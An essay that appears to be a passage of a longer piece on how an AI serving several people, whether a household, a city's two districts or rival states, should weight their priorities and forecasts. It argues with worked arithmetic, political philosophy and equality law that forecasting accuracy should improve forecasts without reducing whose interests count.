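Companies that make household assistants mostly set permissions by role. Google's app has Admins and Members. An Admin controls every device and can remove anyone, including another Admin. Admins also decide whether a Member can change settings or see the home's activity, and a young child's account starts with both permissions off. Home Assistant's smart-home software similarly lets regular users control the home but not change its settings.

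Who is speaking matters more with music. Amazon says its assistant Alexa+ can recognize a voice and choose songs for that person, instead of following what the household has been playing. It also suggests that families register shared devices under one primary account and create a profile for each person. According to Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini*, Siri can recognize up to six members of a home. Guests can also request music, which plays from the primary user's account without changing that user's taste profile.

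OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who built the product, then the user's. A later instruction replaces a conflicting earlier one at the same level. Read literally, this means that if Alice and Bob typed conflicting requests into one conversation, the assistant would follow the later one. But OpenAI also tells its models to consider the intent behind instructions and to ask when it is unclear, so a good assistant would probably check with both of them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) still presents the Spec as the company's framework for resolving conflicts.

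For a few months OpenAI also offered group chats in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) recommended them for partners and roommates, and for settling friendly debates with "an impartial referee". ChatGPT formed no new memories from these chats, so it could not carry a record of who had been right from one chat to the next. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, users could no longer start or join a group chat from July 9, 2026.

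None of these roles, profiles or ranking rules depends on whose predictions came true. Bob could be wrong about the weather every day for a year and keep the same permissions. Shifting priority toward whoever predicted correctly would therefore be new in the home. The existing arrangements aren't obviously fairer, though, since an Admin can remove everyone else without having made any predictions.

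### What tests with several users have found

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 language models on requests from several people at once. In their setup, the AI maximizes a weighted sum of the users' utilities, as in Critch and Russell's theorem. Unlike in the theorem, somebody sets the weights from outside, and they don't change with how accurate anyone's predictions are. Before weighing the utilities, the AI must rule out some actions, such as showing private information to a person who has no right to it.

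They tried three simple cases. In the first, a senior person's instructions took precedence. In the second, only certain people could see a protected resource. In the third, the AI had to find a meeting time that suited everyone, weighting each person equally. They left the harder problem of weighing people's differing preferences to future work.

GLM-5.3, the best model at arranging meetings, still failed in about a fifth of cases. Nearly all the models followed instructions less accurately when users were in conflict. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy, for example, fell from 94% to 87%. Some models also protected private information less well as conversations went on. Claude-Sonnet-5's privacy score dropped from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds.

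The users were simulated and the scenarios came from workplaces, so the figures may not carry over to families. But if an AI has trouble finding an hour when everyone is free, a household shouldn't rely on it to keep track of priority weights during a conversation. Ordinary software could calculate the weights and show them to everyone. Yang and colleagues similarly recommend checking permissions outside the model and letting users contest its decisions. Even a crude rule would be better than having no explicit rule, which they warn may lead a model to favor whoever sounds most assertive.

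Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, studied agents that act for one principal while talking to somebody else, such as a vendor in a negotiation. Such an agent should resist pressure from the vendor and stay loyal to its principal. The robot shouldn't treat Bob this way, since it works for him too. But once Alice has 98% of the weight, the robot has little more reason to help Bob than to help a vendor, so it might treat him like one.

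### Five rules applied to one record

Suppose Alice's record is 58 to 1 better than Bob's, which is what she got from 55 heads in 100 tosses when she gave heads 60% and he gave it 40%. The household could use one of five rules:

1. The robot keeps the priority weights equal whatever happens.
2. It shifts them fully, as the theorem requires.
3. It shifts them, but nobody's weight can go above 60%.
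4. It slows the shift by raising the odds to the power 1/10. Since 1.5 multiplied by itself ten times is about 58, odds of 58 to 1 become 1.5 to 1, and Alice gets 60%.
5. It keeps the priority weights equal but gives more forecast weight to whoever has been more accurate.

| Rule | Alice's priority weight | Bob's time from a four-hour charge | Record Alice needs to get a whole cake |
|---|---|---|---|
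| Equal weights | 50% | 120 minutes | No record is enough |
| Full shift | 98% | 4 minutes | More than 2 to 1 |
| Cap at 60% | 60% | 96 minutes | No record is enough |
| Slowed shift | 60% | 96 minutes | More than 1,024 to 1 |
| Equal priority, forecast weights follow accuracy | 50% | 120 minutes | No record is enough |

The last column uses the earlier cake example, in which the robot splits the cake unless one person has more than 2/3 of the weight. These comparisons come from arithmetic, not from trials in real homes.

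The cap and the slowed shift give Alice the same weight here, but they treat other records very differently. Under the cap, a single head on the first toss would already have taken her to 60%. Under the slowed shift, she needed ten more heads than tails to reach 60%, but her weight can keep rising past that. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, her record would be about 3,300 to 1, which would give her 69% of the weight and the whole of the next cake. A household that wants some shift in priority could use both rules, because the cap protects Bob from a long losing run and the slowed shift protects him from a short one.

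A cap also requires a rule for the part of Alice's lead above it. If the robot keeps counting that part, Bob needs ten more tails than heads to get back to equal weights, but if the robot discards it, he needs only one more tail. Discarding it is kinder to Bob, but the weights then mostly reflect the last few events, which are a poor measure of anyone's judgment.

### Using Alice's forecasts to help Bob

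Under the fifth rule, the robot combines the two forecasts and uses the result when it plans for either person. Suppose Alice puts the chance of rain today at 80% and Bob puts it at 20%. With a record of 58 to 1, Alice's forecast gets about 98% of the weight, so the robot uses a 79% chance of rain.

Bob has some washing to dry, and Alice doesn't care where it goes. Drying it outside is worth 10 to him if the weather stays dry and −10 if it rains, while drying it indoors is worth 2. Bob forecasts a 20% chance of rain, so he expects drying it outside to be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. Under the full shift, the robot judges Bob's interests by Bob's beliefs, so it hangs the washing outside even though his record is poor. Under the fifth rule, the robot expects drying it outside to be worth about −6, so it dries the washing indoors. If Alice is the better forecaster, Bob gains from her skill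 without losing any priority.

Bob may resent a robot that trusts his partner about his own washing. The robot could show him the combined forecast and still hang the washing outside if he insists.

The fifth rule also doesn't remove every reason to lie. If Bob wants to go to the movies, he can pretend to expect rain so that the robot cancels the beach trip, though he risks losing forecast weight.

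Alice's record may also have been luck. If the coin was fair, the robot would put the chance of heads at about 60% instead of 50%. That mistake could hurt both of them, but it wouldn't leave Bob with four minutes of the robot's time. The fifth rule seems the best default for a household because it uses what Alice knows without giving Bob's interests less weight.

### The price of caution

A cautious rule leaves the couple worse off by their own estimates. Under a 60% cap, the robot always splits the cake, so Alice and Bob each expect 20 instead of the 27 they expected from the color bet. Equal weights have the same effect, with or without forecast weights. The slowed shift does too at first, but Alice would get the whole fourth cake if the first four were all red.

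A slightly higher cap would change the result. At 70%, a single red cake raises Alice's weight to the cap, which is above 2/3, so she gets the whole cake. Each of them again expects 27, but the cap doesn't protect the loser's half. A household can't tell whether a cap is strict until it knows which decisions depend on the weights.

A simpler rule keeps the priority weights equal and lets Alice and Bob make separate bets. They could agree that whoever is right about a cake gets that cake and nothing else, much as Critch and Russell's two people bet on Michael Jackson's birth year. For two cakes, each of them then expects 54, compared with 40 from splitting both. The full shift gives each a slightly higher expectation, 54.9, because it splits the second cake if each has been right once.

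The gap grows over a longer series of cakes. Under the full shift, each of them expects, by their own forecasts, to win nearly every cake eventually, so the value of the full shift approaches 30 a cake, while separate bets stay at 27. But separate bets keep most of the gain, and a wrong guess about cake never affects what the robot cooks for dinner. The couple would mainly miss out on bets they never thought of making, and they might not want those anyway.

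### What people may stake

A suitable stake belongs to the person who bets it, and the loss ends once they give it up. For example, Alice and Bob could each bet an hour of their Sunday time with the robot on whether it rains on Saturday. The loser knows what an hour is worth and gets their usual share back on Monday. A free evening is also a reasonable stake if the loser agrees to spend it on something the winner chooses.

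A household would do better to keep medical needs out of the weighing, as Yang and colleagues do with private information. Suppose Bob needs the robot to bring him his medicine at eight, and Alice wants it to run an errand at the same time. With weights of 58 to 1 in Alice's favor, the robot skips the medicine if the errand is worth more to her than 1/58 of what the medicine is worth to Bob. Capping her weight at 60% raises that threshold only to two thirds. If medical needs were kept out, the robot would bring the medicine first and use the priority weights only for the time left over. The same should apply to anything that could injure someone, such as leaving a stove on or a door unlocked.

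Privacy needs similar protection. On Google Home, people with access to the home's activity can view its camera recordings and see when others were at home. If priority weight also determined who had this access, whoever was better at predicting the weather could end up watching everyone else. This would be especially dangerous for someone who wants to leave a controlling partner, and who is unlikely to have considered that danger when betting on the weather.

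Children shouldn't stake any priority weight, since by Dworkin's test a child's loss under a rule their parents chose is brute luck. The robot can keep their weight fixed while the adults' weights change, and still learn from the children's forecasts. A bet on an afternoon's outing, like the one between Russell's two children, seems harmless because it ends the same day. Companies already have separate rules for younger users. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, and in group chats ChatGPT limited sensitive content for everyone if one member was under 18.

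Adults can also bet away something that a child needs. If the robot spends Sunday afternoon helping Bob's daughter with her homework, Bob shouldn't be able to bet that time. Guests should be able to ask for things without joining any bets, much as a visitor can play music on a HomePod without changing the owner's profile.

### Minimum weights and expiry dates

With two people, a 60% cap on one person's weight is the same as a 40% minimum for the other. The minimum has to be lower in a larger household. If three adults each keep at least 25%, three quarters of the weight is fixed, and nobody can have more than half.

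But a minimum weight doesn't guarantee Bob anything. If half a cake were worth exactly half as much as a whole one, the robot would give the whole cake to whoever had more weight, and Bob's 40% would get him nothing. A concrete minimum, such as an hour of the robot's time from every charge, is safer. It's also much easier for Bob to check whether he got his hour than to check a weight.

An expiry date limits how long a loss can last. OpenAI's Spec similarly requires that when a model acts on its own, every agreement about what it may do must include a shutdown timer, after which the model stops until somebody confirms a new agreement. A household could have the priority weights return to equal on the first of every month unless all the adults agree to keep them. The weights need to return by default because otherwise the winner could keep the advantage by refusing to discuss it.

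The weights could also fade gradually. Suppose the robot takes the square root of the odds every Sunday and nothing new happens in between. Alice's 98% would fall to 88% after a week, 73% after two, and 62% after three. This avoids a sudden change, but most people would find a fixed date easier to understand.

If Alice's extra weight expires on a fixed date, she has a reason to rush decisions. She might have the robot book the summer holiday on Saturday because her extra weight runs out on Sunday. The robot should therefore use equal weights for any decision whose effects last beyond the expiry date. Forecast weights don't need to expire at the same time, since Alice's record is still useful for judging her forecasts.

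Expiry also gives the loser an easier way out than leaving home. Bob could stop making new bets, honor the ones he has already made and wait for the weights to return to equal. In the earlier example where the robot froze the weights, he could be stuck with 10% permanently.

### The comparison with a trustee

Trustees already have to serve several people whose interests conflict. Section 803 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many US states have adopted, covers this duty. The West Virginia Legislature's *Impartiality* requires a trustee to act impartially when investing, managing and distributing property, "giving due regard to the beneficiaries' respective interests". Pennsylvania's version, in PocketLaw's *Impartiality*, adds that trustees must treat beneficiaries equitably in light of the trust's purposes, but don't have to treat them equally.

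This is a good model for much of what a household robot does. The robot could spend more time on a baby, or on someone with a broken leg, without being partial. But the duty concerns people's interests, and a niece doesn't gain a greater claim on a trust by correctly predicting the stock market. Trustees also normally invest according to one view of the market, whatever each beneficiary believes, which is closer to the fifth rule than to the full shift.

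The terms of a trust can change this. The Illinois General Assembly's *Impartiality* requires trustees to consider any sign in the terms that someone was meant to be favored. By analogy, two adults could agree in writing that whoever predicts the weather correctly gets an extra hour, and the robot could follow that agreement without being unfair to either of them.

The comparison fits Alice and Bob less well in other ways. They bought the robot and can set their own terms, whereas the beneficiaries of a trust often had no part in writing its terms. Alice and Bob may also gamble with what is theirs, but a trustee should be much more careful about gambling on behalf of others. Their children are much like beneficiaries because somebody else chose the terms, so the duty of impartiality applies to them more directly.

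Beneficiaries can also take a trustee to court, but Bob can't sue the robot, and if Alice is the only Admin, the person best placed to correct it is the one it favors. Every adult should therefore be able to see the weights and set them back to equal, whoever bought the robot.

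## Setting the rule for an AI that serves the public

Many of the protections that suit a household work because a few people can talk to one another and change the rule. Suppose instead that a city uses an AI to plan its flood defenses, buses and schools, and the principals are two districts, North and South, with 50,000 residents each.

Hardly any of these residents will have agreed to the AI's rule. Estlund (2009) points out in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that a doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent, but that most people have never consented to the authority of their government. Many residents may have voted for the council that bought the AI, but that doesn't mean they agreed to let their bus service depend on the weather. Others voted against the council, and the children couldn't vote.

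They can't easily leave either. A South resident who dislikes the planning AI would have to find a new home, and perhaps a new job and school, in a city that may use the same AI.

Residents also have a claim to equal standing, which means the council should count a benefit to one of them as much as an equal benefit to another. The council can still give districts different numbers of buses based on need. South may need more if fewer people there own cars, for example, but a poor forecast doesn't reduce anyone's need for a bus. The stakes are also higher than in the cake example, since someone who loses their only bus to work may lose their job.

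### Two wet years

North and South start with equal weights. North's model gives every year an 80% chance of being wet, and South's gives it 20%. The next two years are wet. Each wet year multiplies the odds in North's favor by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so after two years the odds are 16 to 1 and North has 94% of the weight.

The AI could use this to weight the forecasts. The chance of another wet year is then 16/17 × 80% + 1/17 × 20%, or about 76%. Suppose the city can hire flood barriers for $6 million a year, and a wet year without them does $10 million of damage. The barriers are worth hiring if the chance of a wet year is above 60%. The combined forecast was 50% at the start, so the AI didn't hire them. Now it expects $7.6 million of damage without them, so it does.

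If the AI uses the same figure as priority weight, North's residents also get 94% of the weight in decisions about buses and schools. Dividing 34 buses in proportion to the weights would give North 32 and South two. If there is money for one new school, the AI builds it in North unless the school would do more than 16 times as much good in South.

| | At the start | After two wet years |
|---|---|---|
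| North's share of the weight | 50% | 94% |
| Combined chance of a wet year | 50% | 76% |
| Flood barriers | No | Yes |
| Buses, if the weights set priority | 17 each | 32 for North, 2 for South |
| Buses, if the weights only affect forecasts | 17 each | 17 each |

Two dry years would make the weights equal again, and the city could then move the buses back. It couldn't move the school.

North may also have been lucky. If wet and dry years are really equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the first two years are the same, which is enough to give one district 94%. The resulting forecasting error costs the city little. It spends $6 million on barriers to avoid an average of $5 million in damage, wasting $1 million a year until the forecast improves. But if the same error sets the districts' priority, South loses 15 of its 17 buses.

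### One number doing two jobs

The difference between these uses is easy to miss because they give the same answer for the flood barriers. Suppose each district would pay $3 million for barriers that would save it $5 million in a wet year. By their own forecasts, North expects to gain 0.8 × $5 million − $3 million = $1 million, and South expects to lose $3 million − 0.2 × $5 million = $2 million.

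Under the full shift, the AI multiplies North's gain by 16/17 and South's loss by 1/17, which gives a net of about $0.82 million in favor of the barriers. If the AI instead counts both districts equally and uses the combined forecast, each district gains about 0.765 × 5 − 3, which is also $0.82 million. Someone watching the AI decide about barriers can't tell which kind of weight it is using.

The answers match because the districts share the goal of losing as little money as possible and disagree only about the weather. With the buses, the districts may agree exactly about how many people will ride each route, but each wants the buses for itself. Better forecasts can't settle that conflict, so the outcome depends almost entirely on each district's priority weight. A council pleased with the AI's flood decisions might let it use the same weights for buses, without noticing that they now decide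 who gets the buses rather than settle a disagreement about the weather.

Suppose the city adds a third forecaster, the national weather service, which gives every year a 50% chance of being wet, and starts all three models with equal weight. After two wet years, North's model has 69% of the weight, the weather service has 27% and South's model has 4%. The combined forecast is a 69% chance of a wet year, which seems a sensible use of all three records. But if these weights also set priority, the weather service would be entitled to nine buses.

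### From knowing better to counting for more

People have long debated whether those who know more should have more political power. Most of this debate concerns votes. A vote can express both what a person thinks will happen and what that person wants, so an argument for extra votes may support only one of the AI's two weights.

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill argues that everyone should have a voice, but not an equal one. When two people who share an interest in a matter disagree about it, he thinks the wiser one's opinion is worth more. He would give extra votes to university graduates, people who pass an examination, and people who have done certain kinds of skilled work for about three years. He accepts wealth only as a temporary test, because he thinks success in life depends more on accident than on merit.

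For the two districts, this is a decent argument for giving North more weight in forecasts. But Mill also says that only a fool takes offense at the idea that there are others whose opinion, "and even whose wish", deserves more consideration than his own. He defends the claim about opinions at length but mentions wishes almost in passing. South's residents could accept that North understands rain better than they do and still ask why North's wish for buses should count for more.

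Mill would have rejected the AI's rule anyway, since he insists that people with extra votes must never be able to outweigh the rest of the community. In a city with two equal districts, giving North even 51% of the influence breaks this limit. He also wants extra votes to be open to anyone who can show the necessary ability, however poor. The AI assigns influence by address instead, so a South resident who always correctly expected wet years loses influence, while a North resident who wrongly expected a drought gains it.

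The best-known modern defense of giving power to the knowledgeable is more cautious, because it depends only on the claim that incompetent people shouldn't have power over others, not that experts deserve to rule. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, argues that it is unjust to force important decisions on people when those who make them are incompetent or morally unreasonable, as when a jury ignores the trial and convicts the defendant anyway. He argues that voters who choose a government this way do an injustice to everyone who has to live under it, so the law should limit voting to competent citizens.

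South's residents may not be incompetent in this sense. Brennan judges competence by how people reached a decision, not by whether it turned out to be correct, while the shifting rule depends only on how well the forecasts matched events. South could have studied the rainfall records carefully and still been wrong. Its own model gave a 4% chance of two wet years in a row.

Having less power over others is also different from having one's own interests count for less. As Brennan notes, democracies already stop children from voting because they lack competence, but nobody concludes that a city planning its schools should care less about children. We want a surgeon to know more than the patient, but that doesn't make the surgeon's health more important. Even if Brennan is right about voting, his argument shows at most that South should have less say over the weather forecast.

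Moraro (2018) objects in *Against Epistocracy* that Brennan mistakes competence for trustworthiness and overlooks that bad voting affects some citizens more than others. Both objections apply here, since North might forecast the weather very well but use its influence to help itself, and people who live by the river have the most to lose from a bad forecast.

Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them authority. He calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy, and asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In a 2006 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan on the website Cato Unbound, he tests the argument for rule by experts on Catholics instead of economists. If knowing best were enough to justify ruling, we could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule just by deciding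 whether Catholicism was true, and if Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide.

Estlund thinks that a claim to expertise can justify authority only if it is acceptable from every reasonable point of view, including mistaken ones. It need not be acceptable from crazy or vicious ones. Reasonable people can suspect that whatever makes a group knowledgeable is linked to something that narrows its outlook. For example, North may forecast well because it is rich enough to run its own weather stations, but its residents may know little about buses because they all drive.

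In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund accepts that bosses can be legitimate. Caplan replies in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a much better reason than "because there are more of us". Caplan has a point about the barriers, since going by the majority view would be a poor way to predict floods if most residents expected a drought. But knowing more about rain doesn't give a resident a stronger claim to a bus.

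Estlund thinks accuracy matters too, because if only fairness mattered, we could replace elections with a coin toss. In his view, people should respect a jury's verdict partly because trials tend to convict the guilty, and partly because all reasonable people can see that they do. Giving more weight to people whose forecasts came true could pass a similar test fairly easily, since anyone can look up whether a year was wet. A voter exam is harder to justify. Brennan concedes that it seems to fail Estlund's requirement, because reasonable people will disagree about where to draw the line, but he thinks restricted voting would still be less unjust than letting everybody vote.

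### Can rain show whose values are right?

North could avoid this debate by claiming that its wishes are better. Critch noted in 2017 that one can read the weights in the theorem as beliefs about which principal's values are correct. On this reading, the city's AI started out 50% sure that it ought to do what North wants, and after two wet years it is 94% sure.

Critch found this reading a bit unnatural because it takes the imaginary coin from the proof literally. But he also noted that many people feel moral questions have objective answers that they can find by observing the world. Someone who gave more and more weight to one set of values in this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

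Officials could make the same mistake. If North's rain forecasts were right for ten years, its views about education might start to look like common sense. But if North wants the schools to teach more music and South wants more sport, North's forecasting record is not evidence that music is better.

Some disagreements about values depend on facts. South may want outdoor playing fields only because it expects dry weather. The AI can tell South's residents that the fields would probably be under water in three years out of four, and they may prefer a gym. The AI is then using North's forecast to correct a belief, while still giving full weight to South's wish for sport.

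### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

In *Futarchy*, the economist Hanson proposes a form of government that separates choosing goals from predicting which policies will achieve them. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and people bet on which policies would raise it. If the betting clearly favors a proposal, it becomes law. Hanson thinks governments often adopt harmful policies that experts could have warned them about. But putting the experts in charge wouldn't solve this, because they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts.

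In the city, every resident would have one vote for the council, which would define a score combining flood damage, travel times and school performance. People could bet on what the score would be if the city hired the barriers, and separately on what it would be if the city didn't. The city would hire the barriers if the predicted score was clearly higher with them, and would cancel the bets about whichever option it rejected. North's residents could make money from expecting rain, but they wouldn't get an extra vote on how much bus journeys count toward the score.

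Hanson (2013), in *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, gives several examples of markets that forecast well. Trading in orange juice improved on the US government's weather forecasts, and betting markets beat Hewlett Packard's own forecasts of its printer sales. Weather and printer sales are much easier to measure than the welfare of a city, and a good forecast of a badly designed score could do harm. If the council left travel times out of the score, accurate betting would not protect South's buses. The paper considers thirty-three issues in designing such a system.

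A more serious objection for this purpose is that the winners still gain money, which they can use to gain influence. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) proved in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that when everyone in a market bets by the Kelly criterion, the market's forecast is the average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by wealth. Money changes hands as Alice and Bob's tokens did, so if the two districts start with equal amounts, after two wet years North has 94% of the money and the market forecasts a 76% chance of rain.

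The priority shift then returns in another form, because North can spend its winnings on election campaigns, including campaigns to change how the council measures welfare. Rethink Priorities raises a related concern in its list of problems with futarchy: the rich would generally have more influence than the poor, and might even manipulate the markets to buy the policies they want. In the interview with Filan, Critch similarly complained that the stock market leaves out people who have no powerful institution to help them with financial decisions.

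Smaller bets would reduce this imbalance. If both districts stake only half the Kelly amount, North ends up with 77% of the money instead of 94%, but the forecast rises only to 66% instead of 76%. In such a market, a trader's money determines how much their forecast counts, so anything that slows the transfer of wealth also slows improvement in the market's forecast.

A public AI can avoid this problem because it doesn't need anyone to bet. It can score the two models itself and record their weights as numbers that nobody can spend, much as it would under the fifth household rule. The city doesn't have to move any buses, and the forecast is just as accurate. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a forecast weighted this way stays close to the best one available, whatever happens. If two models start with equal weights, the combined forecast always gives the actual weather at least half the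 probability that the better model gave it.

The city may lose some of the incentive to be accurate. Hanson's traders take care because mistakes cost them money. The city could offer small prizes for good forecasts and pay for them out of general taxes, so that South's residents don't become poorer than North's each time they get the weather wrong. It would also need to publish the models and let independent forecasters compete with them, because even pure forecast weight can affect who gets public money. If only North were at risk of flooding, for instance, the city would spend South's taxes on North's barriers because of North's own forecast.

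### Treaties between rival states

The strongest case for some shift in priority in public life involves states that would otherwise build rival systems. Critch and Russell hope to prevent a race in which neither state would have enough time to make its system safe. Cooperation is most valuable here because an unsafe system could harm people all over the world.

States are also better placed to make such a bet than South's residents. A government can study the treaty, hire its own forecasters and refuse to sign.

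Suppose two states, East and West, could share an AI with 100 units of capacity, and each values every unit equally. Each is confident it would win a race, so it thinks building its own system would be worth 55 units and would turn down an equal split, worth 50. But they disagree about some future event, and each is 90% sure it is right. If a treaty gives 60 units to whichever state is right and 40 to the other, each expects 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58 units, which is more than 55, so both sign.

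The full rule would go much further and give all 100 units to whichever state predicted better, because each extra unit is worth as much as the last. Each state would expect 90 units and be even more eager to sign, but both would have preferred the treaty to the race for less. The argument from cooperation supports only a shift large enough to get both states to sign.

A small shift also makes it easier to keep the loser in the treaty. Suppose the race would be so wasteful that the two states would end up with 60 units between them, or 30 each on average. With a small shift, even the loser gets 40 under the treaty. If it still believes it could get 55 by leaving, a penalty of more than 15 units would keep it in. Under the full rule, the loser gets nothing, so the penalty would have to be more than 55.

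The states should choose carefully what they bet on, since governments can have insiders' advantages too. A bet on whether there will be a border clash next year would be especially dangerous, since either state could start one to win the bet.

Each government is also betting on behalf of people who never agreed to the treaty. If West loses, it might be fair for its space program to get less computing time, but the shared system should still protect its hospitals from cyberattacks. The treaty could reserve enough capacity for such services in both states and let the weights affect only the rest. Winning also wouldn't give East's government a reason to favor those of its citizens who forecast better.

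It is uncertain how much theory can help with such treaties. Critch told Filan that during the Cold War the RAND Corporation asked leading game theorists, including Robert Aumann and Thomas Schelling, to devise protocols for nuclear disarmament, and that they admitted failing. He also hoped we wouldn't lock the future into an arrangement that excludes huge numbers of people. An expiry date, like the one for a household, would reduce that danger if the two states could still negotiate when the treaty expired.

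### Legal duties of equal treatment

A council's freedom to shift priority also depends on the law. Equality laws generally apply to a public body's decisions whether an official or an AI makes them, but they weren't written with priority weights in mind, so applying them to those weights involves some guesswork.

In the United States, the Fourteenth Amendment forbids states, and therefore cities, to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the Supreme Court held that state legislative districts must have roughly equal populations, so that one person's vote counts about as much as another's. An AI that plans bus routes isn't a legislature, so this ruling may not cover it. But 94% for North would give South's residents far less influence than the Court would allow in a state legislative election.

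The Court later made an exception in a case close to the flood example. In *Salyer Land Company v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973), it allowed a California water district to give votes only to landowners, in proportion to the value of their land, because the district had a narrow purpose and its work mostly affected them. A separate flood board might therefore have more freedom than a council that also runs buses. But the landowners had more votes because they had more at stake, not because they had made accurate predictions.

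For most other decisions, US courts ask only whether treating people differently is rationally connected to a legitimate purpose. Renting barriers because of a good forecast easily passes that test. It is harder to see how rewarding North for expecting rain would serve any purpose of a bus service, although courts usually give governments a lot of leeway.

In Britain, section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. In 2020, in a case brought by Edward Bridges, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. A council that buys a planning AI would similarly be unwise to rely on the seller's word that the AI's weights are harmless.

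The British duty protects people with certain characteristics, such as race, sex and disability, rather than districts. If South had many more disabled residents than North, taking away South's buses could well be unlawful unless the council could justify it. If the two populations were alike, the duty might not help South at all.

Religion or belief is also a protected characteristic, but this probably wouldn't cover South's forecast. In *Grainger v. Nicholson* (2009), an employment appeal tribunal ruled that a belief in man-made climate change could qualify for protection. It distinguished such beliefs from opinions that rest on the information currently available, and a forecast of a 20% chance of a wet year sounds much more like an opinion.

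Where the law leaves this open, a council could state in its contract with the AI's supplier that forecasting records may affect only forecasts. An auditor could test this by running the AI on two copies of the city's records, one in which North predicted the last two years correctly and one in which South did. The weather and the combined forecast would be the same in both. If the bus timetables differ, the AI is still using forecasting records to decide whose interests count.
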